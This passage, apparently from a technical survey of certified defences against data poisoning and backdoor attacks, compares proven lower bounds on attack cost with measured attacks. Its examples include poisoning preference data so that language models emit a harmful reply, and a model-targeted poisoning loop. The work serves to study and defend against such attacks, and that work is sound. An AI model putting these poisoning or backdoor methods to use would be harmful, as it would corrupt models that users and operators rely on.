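The proof compares a clean training run with an attacked one. All the attackers strike once, in the same round. They may scale up their updates but must compute them from backdoored data, and the proof limits how much those data can be changed. These restrictions limit the distance between the clean and attacked models after that round. In later rounds, both runs go through the same honest training, clipping and noise, which can't make the two sets of possible models easier to tell apart. The noisy copies therefore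 vote in similar proportions in both runs, and a label with a large enough lead stays the same.

The certificate gives a maximum size for the changes to the data, given the number of malicious clients. To bound attack cost, an operator has to fix a size and raise the number of clients until the guarantee fails. The result holds only for attackers who follow this pattern.

*FLCert* gives CRFL a certified accuracy of 0 with a single malicious client, because a real attacker can alter its own data as much as it likes. The 0 means that CRFL's guarantee doesn't apply to such a client, not that one client broke CRFL in practice. CRFL's noise can also make the model much less accurate. When *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against F3BA, a backdoor attack, enough noise to stop the attack in most rounds cut the model's accuracy by nearly half compared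 with plain federated averaging.

### Bounding every model that training could produce

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies a training procedure without changing it. The method calculates a region that contains every model the procedure could produce if the attacker poisons up to a given number of instances. One version limits how much the attacker can change each instance, while another allows arbitrary new instances. Both assume the attacker knows the data, the starting parameters and all the settings.

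Suppose a training step uses 100 instances, up to two of which may be poisoned. The procedure computes a change to a parameter from each instance, caps each change between −1 and 1, averages all 100 and multiplies the average by a learning rate of 0.1. Poisoning one instance can shift its capped change by at most 2. Poisoning two can therefore shift the average by at most 0.04, which leaves the parameter within 0.004 of the value it would have had after this step without poisoning.

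In the next step, the honest instances' proposals are uncertain too, because they depend on the parameter. The method accounts for this uncertainty at each step until training ends. If every model in the final region gives a test input the same label, no attack with two poisoned instances can change that label, so the attack cost is at least three. The operator can then repeat the calculation with more poisoned instances until it can no longer guarantee the label.

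The slack comes from models in the region that no attack could produce. A simple interval calculation allows every parameter to take its worst value at once, even if no poisoned dataset would have that effect. These errors can build up over many steps, so a long training run may end with a region too large to certify anything. Sosnin and colleagues also use mixed-integer programming to get tighter regions.

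Their method avoids training hundreds of models, but it counts instances and so covers only data poisoning.

### Random samples with noise

Bagging certificates assume that the attacker controls the output of every model whose training sample contains a poisoned instance. This is often too pessimistic when the attacker can make only small changes, because noise can hide them. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* combines bagging with noise. Each model trains on a random sample of instances, with noise added to their features and sometimes to their labels.

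If the attacker poisons 1% of the instances and each model trains on 50 drawn at random, about 60.5% of the samples contain no poisoned instance, 30.6% contain one, 7.6% contain two, and the rest contain more. With bagging alone, the proof has to assume that the attacker controls the 39.5% of models trained on at least one poisoned instance.

Suppose the defender also adds Gaussian noise whose standard deviation equals the largest change the attacker can make to an instance. The attacker can then change the probability of any particular vote by at most 38 percentage points if the sample contains one poisoned instance, and by at most 52 if it contains two. Averaged over all samples, the limit is about 16.5 points. A label that leads by 70% to 30% would still win by at least 53.5% to 46.5%, whereas bagging alone could not guarantee that it wins.

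This example measures the difference between clean and poisoned training by the total variation distance, one of a family of measures called f-divergences. The framework can use several f-divergences at once. Hockey-stick divergences, which belong to the same family, are closely related to differential privacy and can give tighter certificates.

The framework covers attackers who alter a limited number of training instances, but don't add or remove any, and who may also add a small trigger to the test input. When distinguishing 1s from 7s in MNIST, certified accuracy against backdoors was over 45% with 2% of the training images (about 260) poisoned. RAB, an earlier method that adds noise but doesn't draw samples, could certify nothing beyond 0.5%. For attackers who alter images and labels but add no trigger, some guarantees on the same digits held with up to 3.5% of the training images poisoned.

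These results are weaker than they may seem. A model that always answers "1", whatever its training data, would classify slightly more than half of these test images correctly. The attacker could also change each image by a distance of at most 1, equivalent to turning a single black pixel white. In a test on all ten digits without a trigger, most of the advantage over plain bagging disappeared when the limit was 2. The method also requires a lot of computation, since the experiments trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

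### Certificates for generated text

All of these certificates protect a label or another simple prediction. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a change to one token affects everything after it. Many changes are harmless. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request with "I can't help" instead of "Sorry, I can't help" is just as safe.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore certify two properties:

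- **Stability** means that no attack with k poisoned instances can change the text at all.
- **Validity** means that no such attack can make the model produce a particular harmful token or phrase.

Some certified defenses split the training data into separate parts, fine-tune a model on each, and let the models vote on every token. Each poisoned instance can then change at most one model's vote. Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of a reply, and "Sorry" gets 12 votes, "I" gets 6, "Sure" gets 1 and another token gets 1. Moving three votes from "Sorry" to "I" creates a tie, so changing the result takes at least three poisoned instances. Making "Sure" win takes at least six, because it has to overtake both "Sorry" and "I".

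Ghitu and Wicker tested validity with three small language models and 20 shards of human preference data (records of which of two replies people preferred). The attacker could poison only these data. The harmful reply for each prompt was an unsafe one from the dataset, and the table gives the share of prompts where an attacker with k = 9 provably couldn't make the model start with that reply's first token.

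| Model | Each prompt certified separately | Prompts certified collectively |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 55% | 99% |
| Gemma2-2B | 26% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 39% | 93% |

The paper's claim of over 90% validity at k = 9 therefore holds only for the collective certificate. For Gemma2-2B, nine poisoned instances could compromise at most about 5% of the prompts at once, though which ones is unknown. The 26% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who targets a particular prompt. Neither figure covers an equally harmful reply that starts with a different token.

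The printed collective proof also contains errors. Its optimisation problem calculates the largest share of prompts that the attacker can compromise, but the theorem uses the result as the share that stays safe. One of the constraints is also reversed, so the attacker can use only models that already vote for the harmful token. The software may well be correct, because the reported percentages fall as k grows, as the share of safe prompts should, but the printed proof does not establish those percentages.

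The paper's definition counts altering an instance as one removal and one addition, so even k = 9 covers only four altered instances if an altered instance can move to another shard.

Stability is harder to guarantee. At k = 9, simple voting certified the first token for only 10–46% of prompts. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised this to 42–62%, but the certified text still averaged only about one token.

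A separate experiment tested whether an attacker could make a model call the wrong software tool. With 50,000 training instances in 500 shards, the attacker had to poison at least 249 instances in the median case, or 0.5% of the data. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models one after another on one GPU took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

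### The main certificates compared

The certified numbers aren't directly comparable, because a fully controlled client is a much stronger attacker than an image with one altered pixel. The assumptions and costs also differ:

| Certificate | Unit | Target | Main assumptions | Training cost | Main source of slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | client or instance | average loss, or one label | trusted server; for instances, clients follow the protocol | one private run, or up to 1,000 to estimate the certificate | worst-case effects multiply with each attacker |
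| Votes between client groups | client | one label | fixed user IDs, reproducible training | one model per group | one client controls its whole group |
| Collective bagging | instance | number of changed predictions | reproducible sampling and training | many models, plus a hard optimisation problem | one instance controls every model it reaches; small batches |
| CRFL | size of data changes, for a set number of clients | one label | one attack round, changes of limited size | one run, then many noisy copies | worst-case bounds on the distance between models |
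| Abstract Gradient Training | instance | model predictions | known data and training settings | one run, plus bounds at every step | region contains models no attack can produce |
| f-divergence framework | instance | one label, with or without a trigger | changes of limited size, no added or removed instances | 1,000 to 10,000 models | no use of the learner's or data's properties |
| Votes on generated text | instance | any change, or a chosen harmful phrase | poison only in the fine-tuning data | 20 to 500 fine-tuned models | one instance controls its whole shard |

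## How large is the gap between attacks and certificates, and what makes it grow?

A successful attack with U clients puts the true attack cost k* at U or below, and a certificate puts it at L or above. The gap between these bounds has two parts:

U − L = (U − k*) + (k* − L)

The first part, U − k*, is the attack slack, which is how many fewer clients the best possible attack would need. The second part, k* − L, is the certificate slack, which is how many clients the proven bound falls below the true attack cost. Without knowing k*, we cannot tell how much of the gap belongs to each.

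Suppose a certificate gives L = 4 and the best known attack needs U = 30 clients, so the gap is 26. If someone then finds an attack that needs only 12, U falls to 12 and the gap narrows to 8, while L and k* don't change. At least 18 of the original 26 clients were therefore attack slack, because k* was never above 12.

Finding a stronger attack therefore never widens this gap, and "stronger attacks" can explain a wide gap only if nobody has found them yet. The phrase is confusing because researchers also call an attack stronger when it uses more clients, which usually widens the gap, whereas a better strategy narrows it. Xie and colleagues use both senses. They report that their bounds are tight when the attack strategy is strong, but they also describe five or ten attackers as "relatively strong attack settings", where their certificates prove almost nothing.

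### The gap at a fixed number of clients

Most published comparisons measure the gap at a fixed number of attackers, k. They plot the attack inefficacy J (the attacker's average loss) against k for both the attacks tried and the certified lower bound. Adding attackers can widen the gap only if it is measured this way.

The earlier MNIST example with ε = 0.63 shows how this relates to U − L. The table's certified bound comes from the privacy formula with a clean J of 0.4, and the attack results are invented.

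| Malicious clients | Certified lower bound on J | J under the best attack tried | Gap in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

On a graph of J against k, the certified curve drops steeply and reaches zero at nine clients. The attack curve lies above it and slopes down gently. The curve for the best possible attack is unknown, but it lies somewhere between the two.

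The gap in J is the vertical distance between the curves, and the gap in k is the horizontal distance between them at the target value of J. For an attacker who wants to halve J to 0.2, the certified curve reaches 0.2 at 2 clients and the attack curve reaches it at 20, so L = 2, U = 20 and the gap in k is 18.

The gap in J and the gap in k can move in opposite directions. Between 5 and 30 clients, the gap in J shrinks from 0.32 to 0.08, because the bound can't go below zero and the attack keeps improving. But if the target changes from halving J to cutting it to a tenth, L rises only to 4, while this attack misses the target even with 30 clients, so the gap in k is at least 27.

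### Attacks on private linear models

Ma and colleagues found a gap in J between their attacks and the privacy bound in every comparison. They used 317 artificial points in two dimensions, the 310 spine patients and 1,598 red wines, and let the attacker change from 20 to 100 items, in steps of 20. The best of their four attacks was usually one that began with a trial run, in which the attacker could change every item at a small penalty, and then poisoned the k items that had moved furthest.

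They suggest that the gap may exist because their attacks are not good enough, or because the bound is loose, since it uses only the privacy guarantee and doesn't account for how the victim learns. They also suggest that analyzing a specific learner might give a tighter bound.

The wine experiment shows how loose the bound can be. With ε = 1, the bound falls to about two billionths of the clean J after 20 changes, the smallest number plotted. One of the two learners Ma and colleagues attacked adds its noise to the finished model, so poisoned data cannot affect the noise. If this noise gives the targeted wine's predicted score a standard deviation of 0.3, J can never be less than 0.045 (half of 0.3²), because J is half the average squared distance between the predicted score and the attacker's target. If the clean J is 1, the privacy bound falls below 0.045 after four changes. For a target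 of J = 0.02, the certificate gives L = 4, although no number of changed records could bring J that low.

On the artificial points, with ε = 0.1, one attack was meant to steer the learner towards a particular model. J was 3.43 when the attacker changed ten points and 1.20 when the attacker could change all 317. With all 317 changed, the bound was less than a ten-trillionth of the clean J. A stronger attack might remove some of the remaining 1.20, but some of it must come from the learner's noise.

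The gap in k is harder to measure from these experiments. On the spine data, the attacker needed J below 0.69 for the ten targeted patients to count as normal, and reached it by changing at most 100 records. If the clean J was 1, the certificate implies that at least 4 changed records were needed. The smallest attack tried on these patients changed 20 records, so the spacing between the attack sizes tested could by itself account for much of the difference.

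Ma and colleagues also fixed k at 100 and raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5. J moved towards the bound, so the gap narrowed as privacy became weaker. This happened because the attack worked better with less noise, not because the certificate improved. For a loss that the attacker wants to lower, the bound was already down to 0.005% of the clean J at ε = 0.1 and could fall little further. For a loss that the attacker wants to raise, the same change in ε makes the bound far looser, increasing the permitted rise from a factor of 22,000 to one of about 5 × 10²¹.

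### Backdoors and flipped labels in federated learning

Xie and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for federated learning, using 200 clients each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 805 Twitter accounts for the tweets. Their attackers flipped labels in all three datasets. On the images, they also planted backdoors, both ordinary ones and ones with the trigger split between clients. The values of ε were about 0.37 to 0.43 on MNIST, 0.53 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and 0.41 on the tweets.

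The certified bounds were close to the measured J when there were few attackers and well below it when there were many. When each attacker poisoned a larger share of its own data, J fell towards the bound. Multiplying the malicious updates by 50 or 100 hardly changed J, nor did switching between attack types.

The multiplier made so little difference because the server cuts oversized updates back to the cap. Testing several multipliers can therefore amount to running the same attack several times, so similar results are poor evidence that no better attack exists.

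The closeness at small k is also partly inevitable. With no attackers, the measured J equals the bound, and one attacker can lower the bound only by a limited amount. Suppose ε = 0.37, the clean J is 0.4, and the malicious clients behave honestly. J stays at 0.4, while the bound falls to 0.28 with one client, 0.06 with five and 0 with fourteen. The attacks in the paper did lower J, but even if they had not, J would have been fairly close to the bound at first and far from it later.

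Xie and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap leaves room for either better attacks or tighter certificates, as Ma and colleagues did four years earlier.

### Certified and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues also compared certified accuracy with accuracy under four attacks. Two were Min-Max and Min-Sum, in versions where the attacker knows neither the honest updates nor the server's defence. The others were a backdoor and label flipping, with malicious updates multiplied by 100. The model's task was to tell planes from birds, and at ε = 0.32 its accuracy without an attack was 85.2%.

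| Malicious clients (of 200) | Certified accuracy | Lowest accuracy under the four attacks | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.5% | 85.1% | 37 |
| 3 | 21.9% | 83.9% | 62 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 83.4% | 83 |
| 10 | 0% | 82.4% | 82 |

The gap between measured and certified accuracy grows by 46 points as the number of attackers rises from two to five, because certified accuracy falls by 48 points while measured accuracy falls by less than 2. Beyond five attackers, certified accuracy can fall no further, and the gap narrows slightly as measured accuracy declines.

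With weaker privacy (ε = 0.77), the gap is already 70 points at two attackers, where certified accuracy is 18% and the lowest measured accuracy is 88%.

Ten clients using either the backdoor or the label-flipping attack brought plain federated averaging down to 51%, about as good as guessing, while the private system kept at least 84% under the same attacks. An attack designed for clipping and noise might do more damage, but these results can't show how much more.

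For a target of at most 50% accuracy, the experiment gives no value for U, because no attack with up to ten clients came near that target. The certificate does not rule out that two clients are enough. An 82-point gap in accuracy is therefore compatible with almost any attack cost from 2 upwards.

Some of the gap in accuracy would remain even with a perfect attack and a perfect proof for each image, because the certificate considers each image separately, while a real attack has to use the same poisoning against all of them. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives an example in which the attacker can flip the prediction on either of two test inputs but not both. Individually, 0% of the inputs are certified, but no attack can bring accuracy below 50%. The paper calls the first number "certified fraction" and the second "certified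 accuracy", while Xie and colleagues use "certified accuracy" for the first.

### Why proofs understate the attack cost

The way many privacy-based certificates are calculated also weakens them. A training procedure satisfies differential privacy for many pairs of ε and δ at once, with a smaller δ for each larger ε. The bounds of Ma and Xie use only one of these pairs and multiply its effect by the number of attackers.

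For example, suppose all clients take part in a single round of training, each attacker can shift the sum of the updates by at most the cap, and the server adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of three times the cap. For δ = 0.0029, this gives an ε of about 0.7. If training without attackers produces a model that misreads a stop sign in 1% of runs, how many attackers does it take to raise that to 90%?

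By the one-pair method, six attackers can reach at most 88%, so the attack cost is at least 7. A tighter bound uses the fact that k attackers together can shift the sum by at most k caps. The exact formula for a shifted Gaussian then gives a maximum of 84% for ten attackers, which raises the lower bound to 11 for the same system, noise and target. At a target of 99%, the two methods give lower bounds of 7 and 14.

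Real training has many rounds, each with randomly chosen clients, which makes the exact calculation harder. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* replaces the single (ε, δ) pair with the privacy profile, a curve that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. Its numerical method can combine the profiles of different training and prediction steps. In experiments, the resulting certificates improved on an earlier method by Liu and colleagues, who had tightened the bound of Ma and colleagues, according to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences*.

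Even perfect accounting leaves a gap, because the bound of 11 allows for whichever set of models is easiest for an attacker to reach, and the models that misread this particular stop sign may be much harder to reach.

Certificates that don't use privacy can also fail to certify safe predictions, so *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* calls its own certificate "sound (but potentially incomplete)". The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues avoids these failures for small models, and the next section explains how it helps locate where they arise.

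### Why attacks look weaker than they could be

A new defence often defeats old attacks simply because nobody designed them to get past it. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) explains that ordinary backdoor attacks rely partly on poisoned examples having large gradients, and clipping caps the length of every gradient. The paper's own attack instead chooses poisoned examples whose gradients are easy to distinguish from those of clean data even after clipping. Li and colleagues likewise built an attack specifically for private federated learning.

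Clipping can also make attacks harder without improving the certificate. The privacy guarantee depends on the ratio of the noise to the cap, so clipping without noise gives no formal privacy. If a server kept its cap and turned off the noise, the privacy certificate would guarantee only that an attacker needs at least one client. But the cap would still limit each malicious update, so k* could be much higher than without a cap.

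*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* reports that clipping makes many poisoning attacks perform significantly worse. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) cites an argument by Jagielski and Oprea that the robustness of private training may come from settings other than the noise. If they are right, calculating ε more precisely would still leave much of the gap between attacks and certificates. A tighter certificate would have to account for clipping, the learning rate or the model.

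### Which number moves

The possible causes of a change in the gap have different effects on the three numbers:

| Change | U | L | k* | Gap in k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a better attack | falls | same | same | narrows |
| A looser certificate replaces a tighter one | same | falls | same | widens |
| The server adds a defence whose benefit the proof ignores | same or rises | same | rises | same or widens |
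| Researchers test a new defence with an attack not adapted to it | often rises | same, unless the proof covers the defence | may rise, but less than U | usually widens |
| The target becomes stricter | same or rises | same or rises | same or rises | either way |
| Training becomes noisier | usually rises | rises for J if the clean J stays the same; either way for predictions | usually rises | either way |

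The gap can widen even when security improves. Suppose L is 4, k* is 10 and U is 12. The server then starts clipping updates, which raises k* to 18 and U to 30 while L stays at 4. The gap grows from 8 to 26, although the attacker now needs eight more clients than before. Of that increase of 18, 8 is certificate slack and 10 is attack slack. If clipping had raised U to 30 but left k* at 10, the gap would also be 26, but the system would be no safer than before.

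When δ is above zero, L has a ceiling (nine clients in the example with ε = 0.63), so a stricter target can widen the gap without limit. An attack may need 20 clients to halve J and 150 to cut it by a factor of 1,000, or the noise may prevent it from ever reaching the second target.

Noise has the least predictable effect. On MNIST, Xie and colleagues lowered ε from 1.27 to 0.43 by nearly doubling the noise. If the clean J is 0.4 in both cases, L for a tenfold cut in J rises from 2 to 6. But accuracy without an attack fell from 99.5% to 89%, and a less accurate model may start with a different J. An absolute target, such as an accuracy of 80%, is also easier to reach from 89% than from 99.5%, so k* for that target could fall. If the clients add the noise, it can also hide malicious updates from a filter, which may lower U.

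### When an attack seems to beat a certificate

If L and U are both valid and refer to the same system and target, U can't be below L. If a certificate gives a minimum of 6 clients for an attack and someone succeeds with 3, either the bounds refer to different systems or targets, or at least one of them is wrong.

The attackers may have violated an assumption of the proof, for example by skipping the noise that an instance-level certificate requires. Or the privacy guarantee may cover only added or removed clients, which lowers the bound in the MNIST example from 9 hijacked clients to 5. An attack with 6 hijacked clients could then succeed below the published bound of 9 without contradicting the theorem.

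With backdoors, it is easy to compare an attack and a certificate that apply to different inputs. A certificate may guarantee that a photo of a stop sign keeps its label as long as the attacker controls fewer than 6 clients. An attacker with 3 clients might still teach the model to misread the same sign with a sticker on it. Both results can be correct, because the guarantee covers only the clean photo and the attack changes the photo as well as the training data.

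Xie and colleagues calculate certified accuracy on clean test images. Their formula also works for a photo that already contains the sticker, but the operator would have to know the trigger in advance. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* therefore defines robustness as the prediction staying the same for every combination of changes within two limits, one for the training data and one for the test input. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* also sets a separate limit for the test input, and its certificate doesn't cover triggers when that limit is zero.

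Chance can produce an apparent violation. An attack tested in too few runs may look successful by luck, which makes U too low, and L can be too high because it depends on estimates. Xie and colleagues estimate J from 100 trained models, with losses between 0 and 0.5 on MNIST. By Hoeffding's inequality, if the estimate is 0.4, the true J could be as low as 0.32 at 99% confidence. With a target J of 0.2 and ε of 0.63, the estimate gives L = 2, but a true J of 0.32 gives L = 1, so a successful attack by one client would not be a violation.

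Attack results also vary. Ma and colleagues report J values of 1.08 and 1.20 for what appears to be the same attack on all 317 artificial points. Whether the attack reaches a target of 1.1 would depend on which value is used.

If none of this explains the result, the proof or the software may be faulty. Researchers use attacks to look for such faults. Under a claimed guarantee of ε = 0.63 and δ = 0.0029, one client can raise the frequency of an outcome from 10% to at most 19%. If an auditor trains many models and sees the frequency rise to 60%, the guarantee is wrong, and any certificate based on it is unproven. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* uses poisoning this way to measure the smallest ε that fits the observed behaviour. For one simple private learner, the measured ε was within a small factor of the theoretical one, which left little room for an undetected error.

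When the gap is wide, an attack is a poor check on a certificate. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with two attackers, certified accuracy was 48.5%, while accuracy under the attacks was at least 85%. If a faulty calculation had given a certified accuracy of 80%, the attacks would not have revealed the error.

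## How can one tell a weak attack from a loose certificate?

Suppose the best known attack on a system needs 30 clients and the best certificate gives a minimum of 4. The true attack cost k* could be close to either number. The most direct evidence comes from computing k* exactly for a system small enough to solve.

### Solving small systems exactly

Sosnin and colleagues describe the attack, the training and the final test in one set of equations, and a solver looks for the worst case:

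1. Each training instance has a yes/no variable, which is 1 if the attacker changes that instance. These variables can add up to at most k. An instance whose variable is 0 keeps its original features and label.
2. The model's parameters after each training step are also variables, and an equation ties them to the parameters one step earlier. This is the ordinary training update, with the poisoned instances in place of the originals. Some training rules switch between two cases. The hinge loss, for example, is zero once the model classifies an instance correctly by a large enough margin. A further yes/no variable records which case applies.
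3. Each test input has a yes/no variable for the label that the final model gives it. The solver tries to make the number of wrong labels as large as possible.

This is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. "Mixed-integer" refers to the yes/no variables, and "quadratic" to the terms that multiply two unknowns, such as a parameter and a poisoned feature.

The solver searches for attacks and also computes a ceiling on the number of errors any attack could cause. Any set of values that satisfies all the equations is a working attack. To get the ceiling, the solver allows impossible values, such as an instance that is half poisoned, and calculates the most errors that could then occur. Suppose that with five flipped labels, the best attack found so far causes 9 errors on 40 test points, and the ceiling is 14. Accuracy under the worst possible attack is then between 65% and 77.5%.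 The solver keeps splitting the problem into cases until the best attack causes as many errors as the ceiling allows. Repeating this for increasing k gives k*.

Sosnin and colleagues call their method sound and complete. A sound method never certifies anything false, and a complete one certifies everything that is true. A method that certifies nothing is sound but useless. Most certificates are sound but not complete, so when one fails to certify a prediction, the prediction may still be safe.

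The systems they solved are tiny. Every model had a single linear layer, and each problem had a time limit of one hour. On 100 artificial points in two interlocking half-moons, the solver could prove the worst case for up to five flipped labels but not for six. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 points out of 100, and 1.2 billion to choose 6. But the difficulty depends on more than the number of changes. For a model that predicts the progression of diabetes from 320 patients' records, they found the most disruptive attack that changes up to 50 labels by a limited amount. That problem was probably easier because, with this model's loss and unchanged features, every training step is a linear equation.

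Earlier certificates of the same general kind, including Abstract Gradient Training, could guarantee only 0% accuracy in every setting that Sosnin and colleagues tried. Wherever the exact worst-case accuracy is above 0%, the whole difference is certificate slack (k* − L, if measured in poisoned instances). But this comparison probably makes the older methods look worse than they usually are. Sosnin and colleagues attribute the zeros to using smaller datasets than those in earlier work, and one poisoned instance has more influence among 100 than among 10,000.

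The exact method can also help find the step where an older certificate becomes loose. A researcher could replace the exact equations with the older method's approximations, one training step at a time, and see when the ceiling jumps.

When the solver runs out of time, it still returns a valid attack and a valid upper bound, but different methods improve each one. In a test where the attacker could replace 8 of 80 flowers in the Iris dataset, tighter limits on the variables lowered the upper bound faster but hardly improved the attack. A separate search that swapped poisoned and clean instances and retrained the model found strong attacks quickly.

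The exact method can't directly show how loose a privacy certificate is, because the method fixes the random seed, while the certificate averages over noise the attacker can't predict.

A related exact method covers flipped labels in graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them, such as citations between papers. According to Sosnin and colleagues, the method analyses an approximation of the network, the neural tangent kernel, which matches the real network only when its layers are infinitely wide. They warn that the guarantees may be incomplete for a network of ordinary width. Unless someone also bounds the approximation error, the method's answer could be too high or too low for the real network.

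### Attacks that match the proof

For some classifiers, researchers can construct an attack that needs only one more poisoned instance than the certificate covers. The lower bound L then equals k*, and any attack that needs more than k* poisoned instances is weaker than it could be.

*FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) proves a result of this type for few-shot classification, where a user gives a large pretrained model a handful of labelled examples per class. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images end up close together. To classify a new image, FCert measures its distance from every example. Within each class, it discards the K′ largest and K′ smallest distances and averages the rest. It then picks the class with the smallest average.

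Suppose there are five examples each of dogs and cats, and K′ is 2, so that only the middle distance in each class counts:

| | Distances from the new photo | Middle distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| Cats | 2.5, 3.5, 4.8, 6, 7 | 4.8 |

The photo is closer to the dogs. An attacker who changes one example can raise the dogs' middle distance to 4 or lower the cats' to 3.5, but neither is enough to change the label. An attacker who changes two examples can do both, by replacing the dog at distance 3 with a copy of the dog at 5, and the cat at 4.8 with a copy of the cat at 2.5. The label then changes to "cat", so the attack cost is exactly 2. The attacker only needs copies of images already in the set, so the attack is certainly possible.

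The match can fail when the classes are far apart, because the certificate never covers more than K′ poisoned examples. Suppose K′ is 1, all the dogs are at distance 0.1, all the cats are at 1.9, and the pretrained model scales its output so that no distance can exceed 2. The certificate covers one poisoned example, so it implies that an attack needs at least two. But two can only raise the dogs' average to 0.73 or lower the cats' to 1.27. Changing the label takes four, for example by replacing four cats with copies of the new photo. The tightness theorem would need an extra condition to exclude this case.

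Cao and colleagues also prove a tightness theorem for the version of *FLCert* in which models trained on random subsets of clients vote on the label. If the number of malicious clients exceeds the certified limit, there is some training algorithm that is consistent with the observed vote shares and for which the label changes or the vote is tied. That algorithm need not be the one the operator uses.

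The same reasoning applies to the version with separate groups. In the earlier example, 36 of 50 groups voted "cat" and 9 voted "dog", which gave a minimum of 14 malicious clients. Fourteen would be enough if any single client could dictate its group's model, but no number would be enough if every group's model gave the same answer regardless of its training data. The certificate uses only the votes, which are the same in both systems, so it has to give 14 for both.

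A bound can be tight for a whole class of learners and still be very loose for one trained model. The *FCert* theorem, where it holds, applies to the actual classifier, examples and test photo. The *FLCert* theorem doesn't show that an attack on a real system is weak just because it needs more than 14 clients. If someone proved that each group keeps its vote unless at least three of its clients are malicious, the minimum number of malicious clients needed would rise from 14 to 42.

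### An attack and a bound for the same model

Most training procedures have no matching attack of this kind, but researchers can still find fairly close upper and lower bounds on the number of poisoned instances it takes to produce one particular bad model.

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* does this for simple models such as linear classifiers. The attack repeats a short loop:

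1. Train a model on the clean data and all the poison added so far.
2. Find the possible instance on which this model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the largest amount.
3. Add that instance to the poison, and repeat until the largest difference is very small.

The lower bound uses the same differences in loss. Call the target model θₚ and choose any other model θ. Leaving out regularisation (a penalty that training puts on large parameters), the number of poisoned instances must be at least

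[ total clean loss of θₚ − total clean loss of θ ] / [ largest possible value of θ's loss − θₚ's loss on one instance ]

Suppose the total loss on the clean data is 500 for θₚ and 200 for θ, a difference of 300. If each poisoned instance can add at most 3 more to θ's loss than to θₚ's, the attacker needs at least 100 of them. With fewer, θ still has the lower total loss, so training wouldn't produce θₚ. The attack trains a new model in every round, and each one can serve as θ. The paper reports the highest of the resulting bounds.

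It tested this on a linear classifier called a support vector machine. In the Adult dataset, which contains people's personal details and incomes, the attack made the classifier label a low-income group as high-income. In the other two, it lowered overall accuracy:

| Data | Aim | Poisoned instances used | Proven minimum for the resulting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (15,682 clean instances) | misclassify group 1 | 1,866 | 1,667 |
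| | misclassify group 2 | 2,097 | 1,831 |
| | misclassify group 3 | 2,163 | 1,863 |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s (13,007) | 5% errors | 1,737 | 874 |
| | 10% errors | 5,458 | 3,850 |
| | 15% errors | 6,192 | 4,904 |
| Dogs and fish (1,800) | 10% errors | 32 | 15 |
| | 20% errors | 89 | 45 |
| | 30% errors | 169 | 83 |

On Adult, even a perfect attack could reduce the number of poisoned instances needed to produce the same model by only 11% to 14%. On the dog and fish data, it might reduce the number by about half, and the experiment can't show whether that gap comes from a weak attack or a loose bound.

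The paper also compares its attack with an older one called KKT. Against logistic regression, another type of linear model, both attacks used 1,630 poisoned instances on the second Adult group. KKT left accuracy on the group at 95.8%, while the new attack reduced it to 0.5%. Anyone who had tried only KKT would have thought the model robust. There is no lower bound for logistic regression because the researchers could only estimate the largest difference in loss, and an estimate that is too small would make the bound too high.

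An attacker who doesn't aim for one particular model can need far less poison. On the third Adult group, a fifth of the poison, about 433 instances, cut accuracy on the group to 24%. Misclassifying at least half of the group therefore takes at most about 433 instances, far fewer than the 1,863 needed for the final model. Both numbers can be correct because many different models misclassify at least half of the group.

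Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, looked for the one of these models that takes the fewest poisoned training instances to produce. They counted an attack as successful if the model misclassified at least half of a chosen group. They set this threshold because, in earlier tests that required the model to misclassify every member, a few outliers often determined how hard the attack was.

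For each group, they created target models with error rates from 50% to 100%, ran an attack towards each one, and kept the smallest poison set that worked. They then used the models produced by these attacks as new targets. This second round gave the smallest set in 3,736 of 12,317 cases on artificial data, but in only 3 of 2,736 on Adult. They also tried KKT with fewer instances, but it never gave the smallest set.

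They then compared the size of the smallest successful poisoned set with the lowest of the bounds for all the target models. In most cases the two were close, so more efficient poison for the same target models would reduce the number of poisoned instances only slightly. An attack that needs far fewer would have to aim at a different model. The comparison doesn't rule out such an attack, so it doesn't prove that the attacks were nearly optimal.

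In a few cases, the attack needed fewer instances than the lowest bound, because it produced a model unlike any of the targets. A true lower bound on the attack cost would have to cover all of the infinitely many models that misclassify half of the group.

### Auditing ε

A certificate based on differential privacy depends on two calculations. Privacy accounting turns the caps and noise into a value of ε for one corrupted client or instance, and group privacy then extends the guarantee to k of them. Either calculation can make the certificate loose, and researchers can test the accounting separately with an attack.

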